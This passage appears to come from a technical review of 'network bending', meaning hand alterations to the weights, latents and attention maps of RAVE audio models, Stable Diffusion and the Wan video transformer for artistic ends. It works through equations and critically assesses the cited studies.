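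All six participants had at least intermediate knowledge of machine learning, so the study can't show whether Brave makes network bending accessible to people without that knowledge, which was one of its aims. Three had little or no musical experience. Six people were enough to reveal faults in the interface.

Brave and BRAVE are separate projects, though both derive from RAVE. Caspe and colleagues built BRAVE by redesigning RAVE to respond faster and training the new design from scratch. The original RAVE takes about 93 milliseconds to collect and process its blocks and another 12 for its filters. A version trained to look ahead adds 566 more. Percussionists start to notice delays somewhere between 10 and 20 milliseconds, so RAVE is too slow to play like a drum, but the delay is tolerable for someone turning a knob while a loop plays.

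### Why players get lost

*Feature Encoding in VAE-based Audio Decoders* (McCallum and Grierson, 2026) suggests why nobody could give Brave's players a good map. McCallum and Grierson studied the decoders of three RAVE models, one trained on strings, one on drums and one on a pop singer's vocals. They played 500 clips for each of four properties: pitch, tempo, brightness and the width of the spectrum. They counted a neuron as tracking a property if its activation correlated with that property more strongly than in 95 percent of comparisons with shuffled labels.

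With real music, 73 percent of neurons tracked at least three of the four properties. If those correlations reflect what the neurons do, turning one neuron up will rarely change only the pitch. However, with 500 clips, a correlation of about 0.09 was enough to count as tracking, and a correlation that small accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. Bright sounds also tend to have wide spectra, so a neuron that tracks brightness will often track spectral width too. The average correlation with pitch was 0.45 for plain test tones and 0.20 for real music. For tempo, it was 0.76 for regular pulses and 0.20 for real music, so an experimenter who tested only pulses would have expected much clearer control over tempo than the results for real music suggest.

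The study contains no interventions. McCallum and Grierson leave ablation and targeted bending to future work, so for now a reader can use their figures to guess where to alter the network, but not to predict what the change will do.

Another solution is to build a network that people can interpret. In *Audible Networks*, Burred and Cella (2025) force every weight and activation to be zero or positive, so parts of a sound can add up but never cancel. In the last layer, the weights then look like spectra and the activations look like loudness curves. A user can listen to each component alone, and the components add up to the original recording. In a test with two series of trumpet notes and some bursts of noise, three inner units traced the loudness of the three sources. However, each network learns only one recording, in order to take it apart, whereas RAVE can transform sounds it was not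 trained on.

*Neural audio instruments* (2025) suggests that an opaque model can free performers from technical thinking and push them to learn by touch, as they would with an acoustic instrument. The Brave study gives this some support, since players found repeatable effects by trying things. But Brave gave them no way to return to a sound, whereas acoustic players can repeat a fingering.

### Changing weights during a concert

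Kotowski, whose software runs inside Brave, has made such changes a performance practice. *Network Bending as Circuit-Bending Inspired Live Neural Synthesis Hacking* (Kotowski and Font, 2026), presented at the NIME conference on musical interfaces, defines network bending as changing weights and biases by hand while the model produces sound. Kotowski and Font treat instability and breakdown as material for composing. In the spirit of circuit bending, they want people to play first and understand later, if at all. Kotowski's workshop, listed in the ICLC 2025 catalogue, was advertised as not requiring deep technical expertise and used small networks trained on personal recordings.

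Their Bending Log addresses the complaint about lost sounds by recording the changes a performer finds, so that the performer can reuse them in another concert or on another model. How well a change transfers to another model is an open question. Training gives the same position in two networks different roles, so a shift that shortens drum hits in one may do something different in the other. They also experimented with combining the corresponding weights of two models, which they call Network Blending. IRCAM, the Paris institute where Caillon and Esling developed RAVE, has its own tool for manipulating a network's internal representations, TorchBend, which was inspired by circuit bending.

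### Training a network to look for new sounds

Turning knobs at random finds a lot of noise. Meyer, Grierson and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Novelification*, train a small network to do the searching. It sits between RAVE's encoder and decoder and replaces each latent vector x with a new one, N(x). Training rewards N(x) for being far from x, from the other vectors in a reference set, from other new vectors and from the vector for silence. For two vectors a and b, the reward is

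R(a, b) = R′(a, b) + R′(|a|, |b|), where R′(a, b) = k·log(m + 1) − 1/√(m + 1)

Here m is the average absolute difference between the entries of the two vectors, |a| is the absolute value of a, and k is normally 1.2. The reward rises quickly as two vectors start to separate, then more slowly.

The second term stops the network from scoring well just by flipping signs. If a is (2, −1), flipping the signs gives (−2, 1). The average difference is 3, so the first term is about 1.16, but the vectors are identical without their signs, so the second term is −1 and the total is about 0.16. The vector (5, −4) has the same average difference from a, but it scores 2.33 because the absolute values of its entries differ from those of a.

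Rewarding distance alone would lead to noise, so another objective rewards stability. The system decodes N(x) into sound, encodes that sound again, and gives a higher score the closer the result is to N(x). This is a sensible guard against latent vectors that the decoder hasn't learned to handle, and the other systems in this section don't have a similar check.

A slider mixes the old vector with the new one, from fully original to fully "novelified". In Meyer and colleagues' setup, a laptop camera tracks the player's body movements, which determine the original vectors. For a demonstration, they trained the small network on a few minutes of violin and used it to transform Bach fugues. They described the results as "smoother" and "bassier". They also made a piece with the musician Alessandro Bonomi and preferred the sounds the method gave them.

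The makers reached that verdict themselves and ran no user study. The reward also measures distance between latent vectors, but two distant vectors can produce similar sounds. Meyer and colleagues suggest adjusting the objectives to human hearing, which would reward differences that people notice. As in Brave's published examples, the method leaves the decoder unaltered, so it finds unfamiliar sounds that RAVE could already make.

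### Does changing the weights count as network bending?

All these systems go by the same name, but they alter different things.

| Who | What changes | The model's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Broad and colleagues | Activation maps, through inserted transformations | Unchanged |
| Yee-King and McCallum | Activations, through inserted transformations and oscillators | Unchanged |
| Manz and Grierson | Weights and biases, through knobs and a touchscreen | Changed |
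| Kotowski and Font | Weights and biases, during a performance | Changed |
| Meyer and colleagues | Latent vectors, through a trained network | Unchanged |

The first definition of network bending covered only inserts, and Abuzuraiq and Pasquier still describe bending as transforming a model's intermediate outputs. In the 2021 taxonomy of active divergence, both *Brave* and Kotowski's tool would fall under model rewriting. Mick Grierson is an author of both the first network bending paper and *Brave*, so the wider usage comes at least partly from someone who worked on the original definition.

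A weight change and an insert can sound the same to a listener. Brave's change to the biases of the first encoder layer has exactly the same effect as an insert that adds 0.47 to that layer's values before the non-linear step. The difference matters more to the player. If the sound turns to noise, the player can switch off an insert, but needs a reset button, which Brave has, to undo a weight change.

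Inserts also stack, since each one works on the output of the last. Brave's knobs don't, because they always start from the original weights. Someone who draws a curve and then turns the scale knob gets a scaled version of the original layer and loses the curve. Manz and Grierson acknowledge that this interrupted players' work. A better program could stack weight changes too.

The limit on how fast the weights can change is harder to fix, because RAVE's weights stay fixed while it processes each block of sound. With blocks of 2,048 samples, a program can change them at most about 21 times a second, so a wobble of five cycles per second would have only about four steps per cycle. The oscillator in DDSP adds a different amount at each of 250 moments per second, which gives the same wobble 50 steps per cycle. Nobody turning a knob by hand would notice the limit, but a musician who wants the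 network itself to pulse or shimmer needs an insert.

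## Image diffusion models: altering each denoising step

StyleGAN2 makes a picture in a single pass, so an operation inserted into one of its layers runs once. A diffusion model runs the same network 20 or 50 times, and each run starts from the result of the last. Anyone altering it therefore has to choose which steps to change as well as which layer.

### How a latent diffusion model makes a picture

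To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to pictures and has a network predict that noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes some of it at each step. A latent diffusion model does this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion, the open model in many bending experiments, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. That makes 16,384 numbers for a picture whose 512 by 512 pixels need 786,432. The model has three parts:

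1. A text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, the text embedding.
2. A U-Net receives the latent and the text embedding and predicts the noise in the latent. It runs at every step.
3. A decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. It runs once.

The U-Net is named for its shape. Its first half shrinks the activation maps, its middle works on the smallest ones, and its second half enlarges them again. Skip connections carry maps straight from the first half to the second, so fine detail does not have to pass through the middle. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which lets its words influence each region of the picture.

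A rule called a sampler turns the predicted noise into the next latent. One common sampler, DDIM, treats each latent value x as a mixture of a clean value and noise, in proportions a and b with a² + b² = 1. It first estimates the clean value and then mixes it again with less noise:

x̂ = (x − bε)/a

x′ = a′x̂ + b′ε

Here ε is the noise the U-Net predicts, and a′ and b′ are the proportions for the next step. Suppose the proportions change from 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.6. If x is 1 and ε is 0.5, the clean estimate is 1 and the next latent value is 1.1. An insert in the U-Net that raises ε to 0.8 lowers the clean estimate to 0.6, but the next latent value only drops to 0.96 because the sampler adds back part of the extra noise it removed.

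Many systems also run the U-Net twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerate the difference. If c and u are the predictions with and without the prompt, and w is the guidance strength, the sampler uses u + w(c − u). An insert that adds δ to both predictions shifts the result by only δ, because it cancels in the difference. Adding δ to c alone shifts the result by wδ, and also subtracting δ from u shifts it by (2w − 1)δ. When w is 7, these shifts are δ, 7δ and 13δ. Surkov and colleagues found that features they added to both runs of Stable Diffusion XL inhibited each other, so they added them to the run with the prompt and subtracted them from the other.

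### What the later steps do to a change

A made-up example shows how a change can grow, fade or pile up over the steps. Suppose one latent value determines whether the prompt "crane" gives a bird or a machine. At each step, a positive value moves halfway towards 1 (the bird) and a negative value moves halfway towards −1 (the machine). Without an insert, a value that starts at −0.2 goes to −0.6, −0.8, −0.9 and on towards −1.

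| Insert | What happens |
|---|---|
| Add 0.3 once, before the first step | The value becomes 0.1, then 0.55, and ends near 1: a bird |
| Add 0.3 once, after the third step | The value returns to −0.6 and then heads for −1 again |
| Add 0.3 once, after the last step | The value stays near −0.7 |
| Add 0.3 before every step | The value settles at 1.3, beyond anything an ordinary run reaches |

The same small change alters the image's subject if applied in the early denoising steps, disappears if applied in the middle steps, and remains in the final image if applied in the last steps. Applying it at every step can also move the latent outside the distribution the model was trained on.

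Real models settle much of the picture early. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, found that they could predict the final composition before the first step had finished. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* found that, in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a linear prediction from a middle layer's activations accounted for 67 percent of the variation in that layer ten steps later. These results make it likely that an early change will last, but they come from ordinary runs, so they don't show which inserts the later steps would correct.

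### Bending Stable Diffusion to music

In *Network Bending of Diffusion Models for Audio-Visual Generation*, Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban (2024) applied network bending to diffusion models to make pictures that follow music. Prompts were too coarse a control, since a small change of wording can change the whole picture. The random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise, was also unsuitable, because changing it by 1 alters the picture as much as changing it by 1,000.

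Their paper's inserts almost certainly act at chosen denoising steps, although it places them "within the layers" of the U-Net and *AttentionBender* likewise classifies such work as U-Net bending. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier reached this conclusion from the source code, and details in the original paper support it. Its highest layer number is 49, and it uses 50 steps, numbered from 0. Its rotations are 4 by 4 matrices, which fit the four numbers in each cell of the latent but not the hundreds of features inside the U-Net. On this reading, "layer 20" is step 20, and the insert changes the latent once, between two runs of the U-Net. The settings below therefore use step numbers.

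Broad's rotation turns a map in space, whereas Dzwonczyk and colleagues rotate the four numbers within each cell and leave the cell where it is. Their first rotation matrix rotates the second and third numbers, so a quarter turn changes (0.5, 1, 0, 0.2) into (0.5, 0, 1, 0.2).

For the prompt "a floating orb", they report these effects:

| Change to the latent | Step | Effect |
|---|---:|---|
| Add 1 to every value | 40 | Green tint |
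| Multiply every value by 10 | 49 | Stronger colours |
| Set values of at least 0.1 to 1 and the rest to 0 | 49 | A look like stained glass |
| Add 1 to a random 5 percent | 0 | A different background colour |
| Replace x with 0.001 − x | 0 | A different orb, now against ocean water |

Changes at late steps mostly acted like filters, and several gave the gradual control that Dzwonczyk and colleagues wanted. In a landscape image, turning the first rotation matrix through a full circle at step 20 shifted the tint from yellow through green, blue and violet to red. At 225 degrees, where the tint was blue, lakes also appeared in place of valleys.

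Altering the earliest steps could change the subject of the image. "A photo of a crane" gave a construction crane, but after a quarter turn at step 0 it gave a bird. "A match" changed from a matchstick to an imaginary ball game. Dzwonczyk and colleagues call this a semantic shift and suggest, very tentatively, that the meanings of one word may be linked geometrically in the latent space.

There is a simpler explanation. At step 0 the latent is pure noise, and each value is an independent draw from the same bell curve centred on zero. Rotating these values leaves their distribution unchanged, so it is equivalent to choosing another seed. The prompt was ambiguous, and another seed might well have given a bird. Replacing x with 0.001 − x has nearly the same effect, because it flips the sign of every value, which also leaves the distribution unchanged, and adds only 0.001. Dzwonczyk and colleagues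 made all their pictures with one seed. Generating the crane prompt with a hundred seeds and counting the birds would show whether a geometric explanation is still needed.

Rotation does add something that seeds lack, a smooth path from one starting noise to another. One of their methods for making videos uses the same idea. For frame i of k, it mixes two fixed sets of noise, A and B, as

A sin(2πi/k) + B cos(2πi/k)

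The squares of the sine and cosine always add up to 1, so every frame gets noise of the right strength. The video returns to its start after k frames. A smooth path can still cross the boundary between noise that produces a machine and noise that produces a bird, and near that boundary a small rotation can change what the image shows.

To connect the picture to music, the program measures the 50 milliseconds of sound that will play during each frame and uses the result to set the insert. In one video for solo piano, with the prompt "3D mesh geometry", loudness sets the angle of a rotation at step 40. Colours suddenly appear in a black-and-white mesh when a note starts and fade as it decays. The angle covers a full circle, so the loudest possible moment would produce the same picture as silence, which a range of half a circle would avoid. Each frame took about a second on a fast consumer graphics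 card, or about 20 minutes for a minute of video, which is too slow for live use.

Loudness is a single number, and the 2024 paper named machine-made controls as the next step. The journal version, *Generating Music Reactive Videos by Applying Network Bending to Stable Diffusion* (Dzwonczyk, Cella and Ban, 2025), keeps the basic approach, but the examples published with it also use EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound. EnCodec's encoding of the music controls either a general matrix or a rotation in all six planes of a four-dimensional space. More of the sound then affects the picture, but a viewer may find it harder to tell which part of the sound caused which change. For the artwork *The Breathing of this Celestial Machine*, Dzwonczyk went back to loudness and a rotation. Its four videos use the same prompts but different seeds, and a separate part of the music controls each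 one.

### Choosing a layer in ComfyUI

Abuzuraiq and Pasquier's plugin puts inserts inside the U-Net. It works in ComfyUI, an open-source program in which users build an image generator by connecting boxes, called nodes, for the model, the prompt, the sampler and the decoder. The plugin adds nodes that alter what passes between the others.

A user opens the model inspector, which displays the network as an expandable tree, and clicks on a layer. They then pick an operator, such as added noise or one of several transformations familiar from StyleGAN2, or write a new one. The operator runs at every denoising step that follows. Another node displays the layer's activation maps, so the user can compare them with and without the change.

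For their rotation example, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the prompt "analog style portrait of a person", seed 42, 20 steps and a guidance strength of 7. They rotated a different layer for each altered portrait and kept everything else fixed, so any difference between those portraits comes from the choice of layer. They also included an unaltered portrait for comparison, but they didn't describe or measure the effect of rotating each layer.

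The U-Net's structure suggests why such a rotation should look different from one in StyleGAN2. If the insert rotates the maps in the middle of the U-Net, the skip connections still carry unrotated maps to the second half. The next step starts from a latent that already contains this mixture, and the insert rotates the middle maps again. With guidance, the layer runs up to 40 times for a single picture, so a setting that looks mild after one run may be far too strong by the end.

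In a simpler case, Abuzuraiq's *Model Bending (ComfyUI)* adds values from −10 to 30 to a middle layer of SDXL Turbo, a version of Stable Diffusion XL that needs only one to four denoising steps. An accompanying web demo uses stored results, so visitors can try the idea without a graphics card.

The plugin can also change the text embedding, the decoder or an adapter such as LoRA. These choices differ in how much computation comes after the change:

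| Where the change is | How often it acts in 20 steps | What can still modify the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | Changed once, but the U-Net uses it at every step | All the steps and the decoder |
| Latent, between two steps | Once | The remaining steps and the decoder |
| Layer or adapter in the U-Net | At every step, twice with guidance | The rest of that run, the later steps and the decoder |
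| Decoder | Once | Only the decoder's later layers |

Bending the decoder is closest to bending a GAN, because the subject and layout are already fixed and no later denoising step can undo the change. Altering an adapter's weights is a form of weight editing, and Abuzuraiq and Pasquier acknowledge using "bending" more broadly than Broad did.

Small changes to the text embedding let a user explore meanings close to the prompt, including ones that have no obvious wording. The plugin doesn't indicate which direction to move in. Two other projects use sparse autoencoders to look for useful directions, called features. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) strengthens one feature in the output of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) assigns parts of the embedding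 to known concepts in advance. In one example, the prompt is a long description of a girl on a boat, and the method changes her hair from brown to blond without changing the written prompt.

The plugin is free. Metacreation Lab's *Model Bending in ComfyUI* (2026) announced a free two-hour online workshop on it for 22 August 2026. Participants were to bend CommonCanvas, which was trained only on Creative Commons pictures, so artists can use it to avoid the consent problem with NVIDIA's face model.

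### A semantic space in the middle of the U-Net

A user of the inspector still has to work out which layer to change and how. In 2022, Kwon, Jeong and Uh proposed changing the middle of the U-Net, which they called h-space. They used CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, to learn what to add there at each step to give the finished picture a chosen attribute.

Kwon and colleagues had to change the sampling step to make such edits visible, because its two uses of ε partly cancel. In the earlier example, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the next latent value by only 0.14. They used the altered prediction for the clean estimate and the original prediction for the noise that goes back in. The next value is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.78, a drop of 0.32. With more and smaller steps, the two uses cancel more completely, so the correction matters more.

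*Training Free Content Injection Using H Space in Diffusion Models* (2024) used the same space to put the content of one picture into another. The method gradually blends the two pictures' middle activations and needs no training. It also adjusts the skip connections to suit the new content, because they would otherwise still carry the original picture's details.

Surkov and colleagues compared four blocks of SDXL Turbo's U-Net and found that features in the middle block had little effect on their edits. In their interactive tests, an early block mainly influenced composition. One later block was best for adding or changing objects and details, and the other for colour, material, background and style. This doesn't refute Kwon and colleagues, who worked with earlier models that had no text prompts, but an artist can't assume that the middle layer of a new model will be the best one. *Revelio*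 (2025) found that the kind of visual information in a layer depends on the model's design and training data as well as on the layer's depth.

### Painting with learned features

Surkov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the four blocks, using activations from 1.5 million prompts. Each one has 5,120 features. To apply a feature, they add its direction f to what the block computes at each location:

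ΔD′ = ΔD + A·f

A is a grid of strengths, set to zero wherever the picture should stay unchanged. The features were learned from one-step pictures, but they also worked in the four-step version and in the slower Stable Diffusion XL without further training. This matters because a feature whose meaning changed from step to step would be a poor control for a diffusion model.

The researchers tested the features by making two pictures from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, for example with a pig in one and a bunny in the other. They then moved the strongest features of one animal into the run for the other and removed some of the features already there. In eight of the nine kinds of edit, sparse features came closer to the desired result than individual neurons or whole activations did for the same amount of change to the original picture. Moving whole activations was also highly effective,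 so the advantage of sparse features lies mainly in finer control.

Deleting an object was the exception, as the object often moved to another part of the picture instead of disappearing. This may have happened because the prompt still named the object and cross-attention could put it back elsewhere. The test also has limited relevance to practical editing, because choosing the features required a second picture that already contained the desired change.

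Both groups of features suit a drawing tool, and at least two such tools exist. Surkov and colleagues put a demo online in which a user generates a picture, looks at the active features and paints one onto a region. *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* presents Paint With Ember, which the interpretability company Goodfire released in 2025. It uses a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on the composition block of SDXL Turbo, where the picture is a grid of 16 by 16 patches. The features come from training without labels, and a language model then names them from sample pictures, whereas GANPaint needed a segmentation model to match units with doors and trees.

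Goodfire found that single features were too small to paint with comfortably. For example, no single feature represented a whole cat's head, and painting with the strongest feature in a cat's head produced an odd creature. The program therefore groups features that occur together in a given picture into three to eight larger concepts. Painting sets a concept's strength in the chosen patches, erasing sets that strength to zero, and dragging moves the concept.

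Some features adapted to the surrounding image. A feature for hands held to a distressed face gave a monkey paws and gave a Minecraft character block-shaped arms. Painting a "fighting" feature between two animals made them face each other and bare their teeth. These examples were selected, but they would be hard to explain if the features merely pasted in fixed shapes.

When the prompt described one scene and the painted features another, the results were hard to predict, so Goodfire limited the prompt to style after testing the program with users. GANPaint did not have this problem because its generator took no prompt.

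### Targeted edits against a new prompt

*D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares adding a feature's direction with simply putting the change in the prompt, such as typing "red dress". The tests used three recent image models whose denoising network is a transformer instead of a U-Net. A user describes the change in words, and the program picks the one feature whose most typical image patches best match the description. It then adds that feature's direction at every step, but only inside a mask around the object.

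Searching for "red dress" can return a feature for dresses in general. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" before searching leaves mostly the colour. This improved the average edit with all 15 sparse autoencoders tested on each model.

The benchmark has 1,000 cases, covering changes of colour, material, pattern, appearance and shape. The table gives two scores, both multiplied by 1,000. The gain measures how much better the masked region matches the description, and the side-effect score measures how much the rest of the picture changes. For each model, the single-feature figures come from the sparse autoencoder with the highest gain.

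| Model | Gain, new prompt | Gain, one feature | Side effects, new prompt | Side effects, one feature |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SANA-Sprint | 37.9 | 33.4 | 392.8 | 165.6 |
| Nitro-1-PixArt | 36.4 | 22.6 | 289.6 | 54.3 |
| SANA | 39.3 | 30.0 | 421.1 | 242.0 |

On every model, the new prompt produced more of the intended change than editing a feature did, even though it started from the same noise as the original picture. It also changed the surroundings far more, which supports Dzwonczyk's complaint about prompts. On SANA-Sprint, editing one feature achieved 88 percent of the prompt's gain with 42 percent of its side effects. On Nitro-1-PixArt, it achieved only 62 percent of the gain, but with 19 percent of the side effects.

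The comparison favours the features in three ways. Xu and colleagues tried several strengths for each case and kept the one with the highest gain, but tried the new prompt only once per seed. They also used the same model, SigLIP 2, to help choose the feature and to score the result. Finally, the feature edit was confined to a mask while the new prompt acted on the whole picture, so the mask accounts for an unknown share of the lower side effects. Confining the new prompt to the same mask would separate the feature's effect from the mask's. An image editor that takes a finished picture and a written instruction would be an even stronger baseline.

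Choosing a feature's strength still takes trial and error. In one of their examples, doubling the strength of a red-dress feature did not make the dress redder by their measure, but it nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

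## Video diffusion transformers: altering attention maps and neurons

Recent video generators mostly use a transformer where Stable Diffusion uses a U-Net. The transformer cuts the latent into patches and passes them through a stack of identical blocks without resizing the grid. Inside each block, an operation called attention mixes information from the prompt and other patches into every patch. *AttentionBender*, Cole and Grierson's tool for the open video model Wan, lets a user shift, rotate or blur the results of this operation as if they were small pictures.

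### Attention by hand

For each patch, the model computes a list of numbers called a query. For each word of the prompt, it computes two more lists, a key and a value. It multiplies the query with every key to get one score per word, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a query. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum.

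Suppose the prompt has two words, "horse" and "field", and one patch has the query (1, 1, 1, 1). If the key for "horse" is (1, 1, 1, 1) and the key for "field" is (1, −1, 1, −1), their dot products with the query are 4 and 0. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the value for "horse" is 10 and the value for "field" is 0, the patch receives 8.8.

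This is cross-attention, because the queries come from the video patches and the keys and values come from the text. In self-attention, all three come from the patches, so a patch can take in information from any other patch in any frame.

The weights for all patches and words form the attention map. Arranging one word's weights by patch gives a picture of where that word has most influence. Cole and Grierson (2025) had already extracted such pictures from Wan in *Attention of a Kiss*. For a prompt about a white horse in a grassy field, the picture for "horse" is bright where the horse will appear, and the picture for "field" is bright in the background.

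### One block of Wan

Wan's encoder shrinks a video by a factor of eight in height and width and about four in time, according to the technical report *Wan* (2025). The transformer then groups the result into patches of 2 by 2 cells. A video of 25 frames at 368 by 640 pixels becomes 7 latent frames of 23 by 40 patches, or 6,440 in all. The text encoder always supplies 512 lists of numbers, most of them padding when the prompt is short. One cross-attention map therefore holds about 3.3 million weights.

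The smaller version of Wan has 1.3 billion parameters and 30 blocks. Each block applies self-attention, then cross-attention, then a feed-forward network, and adds each result to the patches' activations. *3MDiT* (2025), which builds on Wan, notes that the codes for each patch's frame, row and column are used in self-attention but not in cross-attention, and that the text stays the same from the first block to the last. Because the feed-forward network handles every patch separately, patches exchange information only in self-attention.

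### How AttentionBender alters the maps

The tool intervenes in cross-attention, in six steps:

1. Intercept the weights after softmax, before the model multiplies them by the values. (The tool can also intervene before softmax, but the published experiments did not.)
2. Reshape each word's 6,440 weights into 7 frames of 23 by 40.
3. Transform each frame. If a shift leaves a gap, fill it by repeating the weights at the border.
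4. Renormalise, if the user wants, so that each patch's weights again add up to 1.
5. Flatten the frames back into one long list.
6. Multiply by the values and let the block carry on.

A user can limit the change to certain words, denoising steps or blocks. Here is a row of four patches, with a shift of one patch to the right:

| Weights | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
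| "horse", unaltered | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| "field", unaltered | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| "horse", both words shifted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| "horse", only "horse" shifted, then renormalised | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

When only "horse" moves, the weights in patch 3 are 0.7 and 0.8. Renormalising divides both by 1.5, which undoes part of the shift.

Moving both words has a simpler effect. With values of 10 and 0, the four patches originally receive 9, 7, 2 and 1. After the shift they receive 9, 9, 7 and 2. Leaving the map alone and shifting the layer's output would give the same result. In general, if M is the map, V holds the words' values, and T is a shift, rotation, scaling, flip or blur applied equally to every word, then (TM)V = T(MV). Bending all the words together is therefore the same as bending the activation maps that cross-attention produces. Cole and Grierson contrast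 their method with Broad's because theirs alters attention maps instead of activation maps, but that difference exists only when a user singles out particular words.

Editing attention began with still images. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) copied attention maps from one run into another, so that a lemon cake could become a pumpkin cake with the same layout. They also scaled one word's map to strengthen or weaken that word's effect on the image. Their method could not move an object across the picture. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Cross-Attention to Unlock Zero-Shot Editing*, Motamed later reported control over the shape, position and movement of objects in video.

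### A sweep of 4,560 videos

Cole and Grierson ran nine operations on the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1: scaling, rotation, horizontal and vertical shifts, horizontal and vertical flips, blurring, sharpening and amplification. They used five prompts (a rose in a vase, a galloping horse, a pirate ship in a storm, an actor walking towards the camera and a Hollywood kiss) with three seeds each. This produced 4,560 videos, or 304 for each combination of prompt and seed, each about a second and a half long.

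They compared the results by eye in a grid, with the unaltered videos fixed at the top. The grid makes it easy to see whether an effect recurs across prompts, and showing hundreds of versions side by side guards against relying on cherry-picked examples, which weakens much of the work on bending. But the two makers were the only judges, and they measured nothing. They also used 10 denoising steps, while the Wan report gives about 50 as typical, so the unaltered videos were below Wan's best quality.

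Shifting the attention maps horizontally or vertically moved the main content of the scene in the same direction. Once, a rose ended up intact on the right of the frame, but more often the subject smeared or broke apart.

**Scaling.** Enlarging the maps by a factor of 1.04 made the ship slightly bigger. Larger factors soon deformed it, and Cole and Grierson conclude that scaling works only within a narrow range. The settings in their appendix give eight evenly spaced factors from 0.25 to 3. The next factor after 1.04 is therefore about 1.43, and the useful range could end anywhere between the two.

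**Rotation.** Larger rotations did more damage, and the rose, which is roughly circular, held up better than the other subjects. The printed settings include turns of 45 and 90 degrees but nothing smaller, and a turn of five degrees might have worked.

**Blurring and sharpening.** Blurring the attention maps removed fine texture from fur, leaves and faces but left the composition and most outlines in place. The strongest blur setting is two patches, or 32 pixels, wide, and an ordinary blur of that width would make a face in a video this small unrecognisable. The outlines probably survive because the block adds the blurred result to unblurred activations. Sharpening made petals and sails crisper and sometimes added buildings behind the actor.

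Cole and Grierson also used blurring to make the project's most deliberate artwork. They started from the Hollywood kiss and strengthened the blur in stages. The two faces flattened and lost their individual features, while the pose stayed recognisable.

### Words, steps and blocks

Bending the attention map of a single word usually changed very little, even when the word was the main noun and the transformation was severe. Cole and Grierson suggest that this is because the text encoder has already spread the meaning of a word like "horse" over the rest of the prompt.

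Some evidence from other models supports this. *Towards Understanding Cross and Self-Attention in Stable Diffusion for Text-Guided Image Editing* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generated pictures from prompts of the form "a red car", using ten colours, and trained a classifier to name the colour from the attention map of one word. For the five colours reported, the map of "car" gave the right answer 43 percent of the time on average, while the map of "a" did no better than chance. *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied Mochi, another video model, and still got very similar videos after keeping only the first text token, which marks the start of the prompt. Bending "horse" in such a model therefore leaves most of the information about the horse unchanged.

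Bending steps 0 to 2 changed the layout more often than bending steps 7 to 9, which in many videos left at most small artefacts. This agrees with work on image models. According to *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024), a word's attention map in Stable Diffusion has taken on the shape of its object by about the tenth of 50 steps. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) found that removing cross-attention at the start changed the finished picture, but removing it after the tenth step did not. The *Wan* report says that Wan's predictions with and without the prompt become very similar late in the process. If the prompt has little effect by then, changing where it acts in the frame should also have little effect.

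Bending the six blocks from 13 to 18 had more effect than bending the first six (0 to 5) or the last six (24 to 29). The sweep did not test the blocks in between on their own. All three groups had much weaker effects than bending every block. Cole and Grierson interpret this as resilience and describe a "self-healing" tendency, which resembles the way other parts of a language model can compensate for a removed component. A simpler explanation is that the other 24 of the 30 blocks were still supplying the prompt in the right places.

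Different blocks may be influential for self-attention. Wen and colleagues copied self-attention maps from one video into another, one layer at a time, in the same version of Wan. Copying layer 3 alone made the second video resemble the first, and no other single layer had this effect.

### How can amplification do anything?

Amplification multiplies the whole map by one number. According to the paper's account of the sweep, the tool then renormalised the maps. If so, amplifying every word could not have had any effect. For example, a factor of 1.5 turns the weights 0.88 and 0.12 into 1.32 and 0.18. These add up to 1.5, so renormalising divides them by 1.5 and restores the original weights.

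Yet Cole and Grierson report that factors above 1 strengthened texture and contrast, factors below 1 weakened surface detail, and a factor of 2 sometimes made movement faster or more erratic. Renormalisation was probably off for those videos. The amplification results make sense only if it was, and the settings printed in the appendix include "renormalize: false". However, those settings don't fully match the text. The guidance strength is 6.5 in the text and 4.5 in the settings, and the amplification factors in the settings stop at 1.5, so the printed file can't cover the whole sweep.

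Without renormalisation, the patch in the first example receives 13.2 instead of 8.8. Amplification then scales the entire prompt's contribution and gives the later layers larger values than they usually receive. An easy check is to amplify every word by 1.5 with renormalisation on, which should give the unaltered video, apart from rounding errors.

Two other kinds of amplification still have an effect after renormalisation. If a user amplifies only "horse", its weight rises from 0.88 to 0.92 and the weight of "field" falls. A user can also multiply the scores before softmax. Doubling the scores of 2 for "horse" and 0 for "field" raises the weight of "horse" to 0.98, because softmax exaggerates differences between scores. Wen and colleagues in effect multiplied the scores in one self-attention layer of Mochi by five, and got a very different video that still looked good.

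### Why the horse stayed upright

Flipping the attention maps horizontally often gave the videos a roughly mirrored layout, with heavy distortion. Flipping them vertically left everything upright, with the sky still above the ground and the petals above the stem. The horse kept a recognisable eye and mane, but its nose began to look like a hoof.

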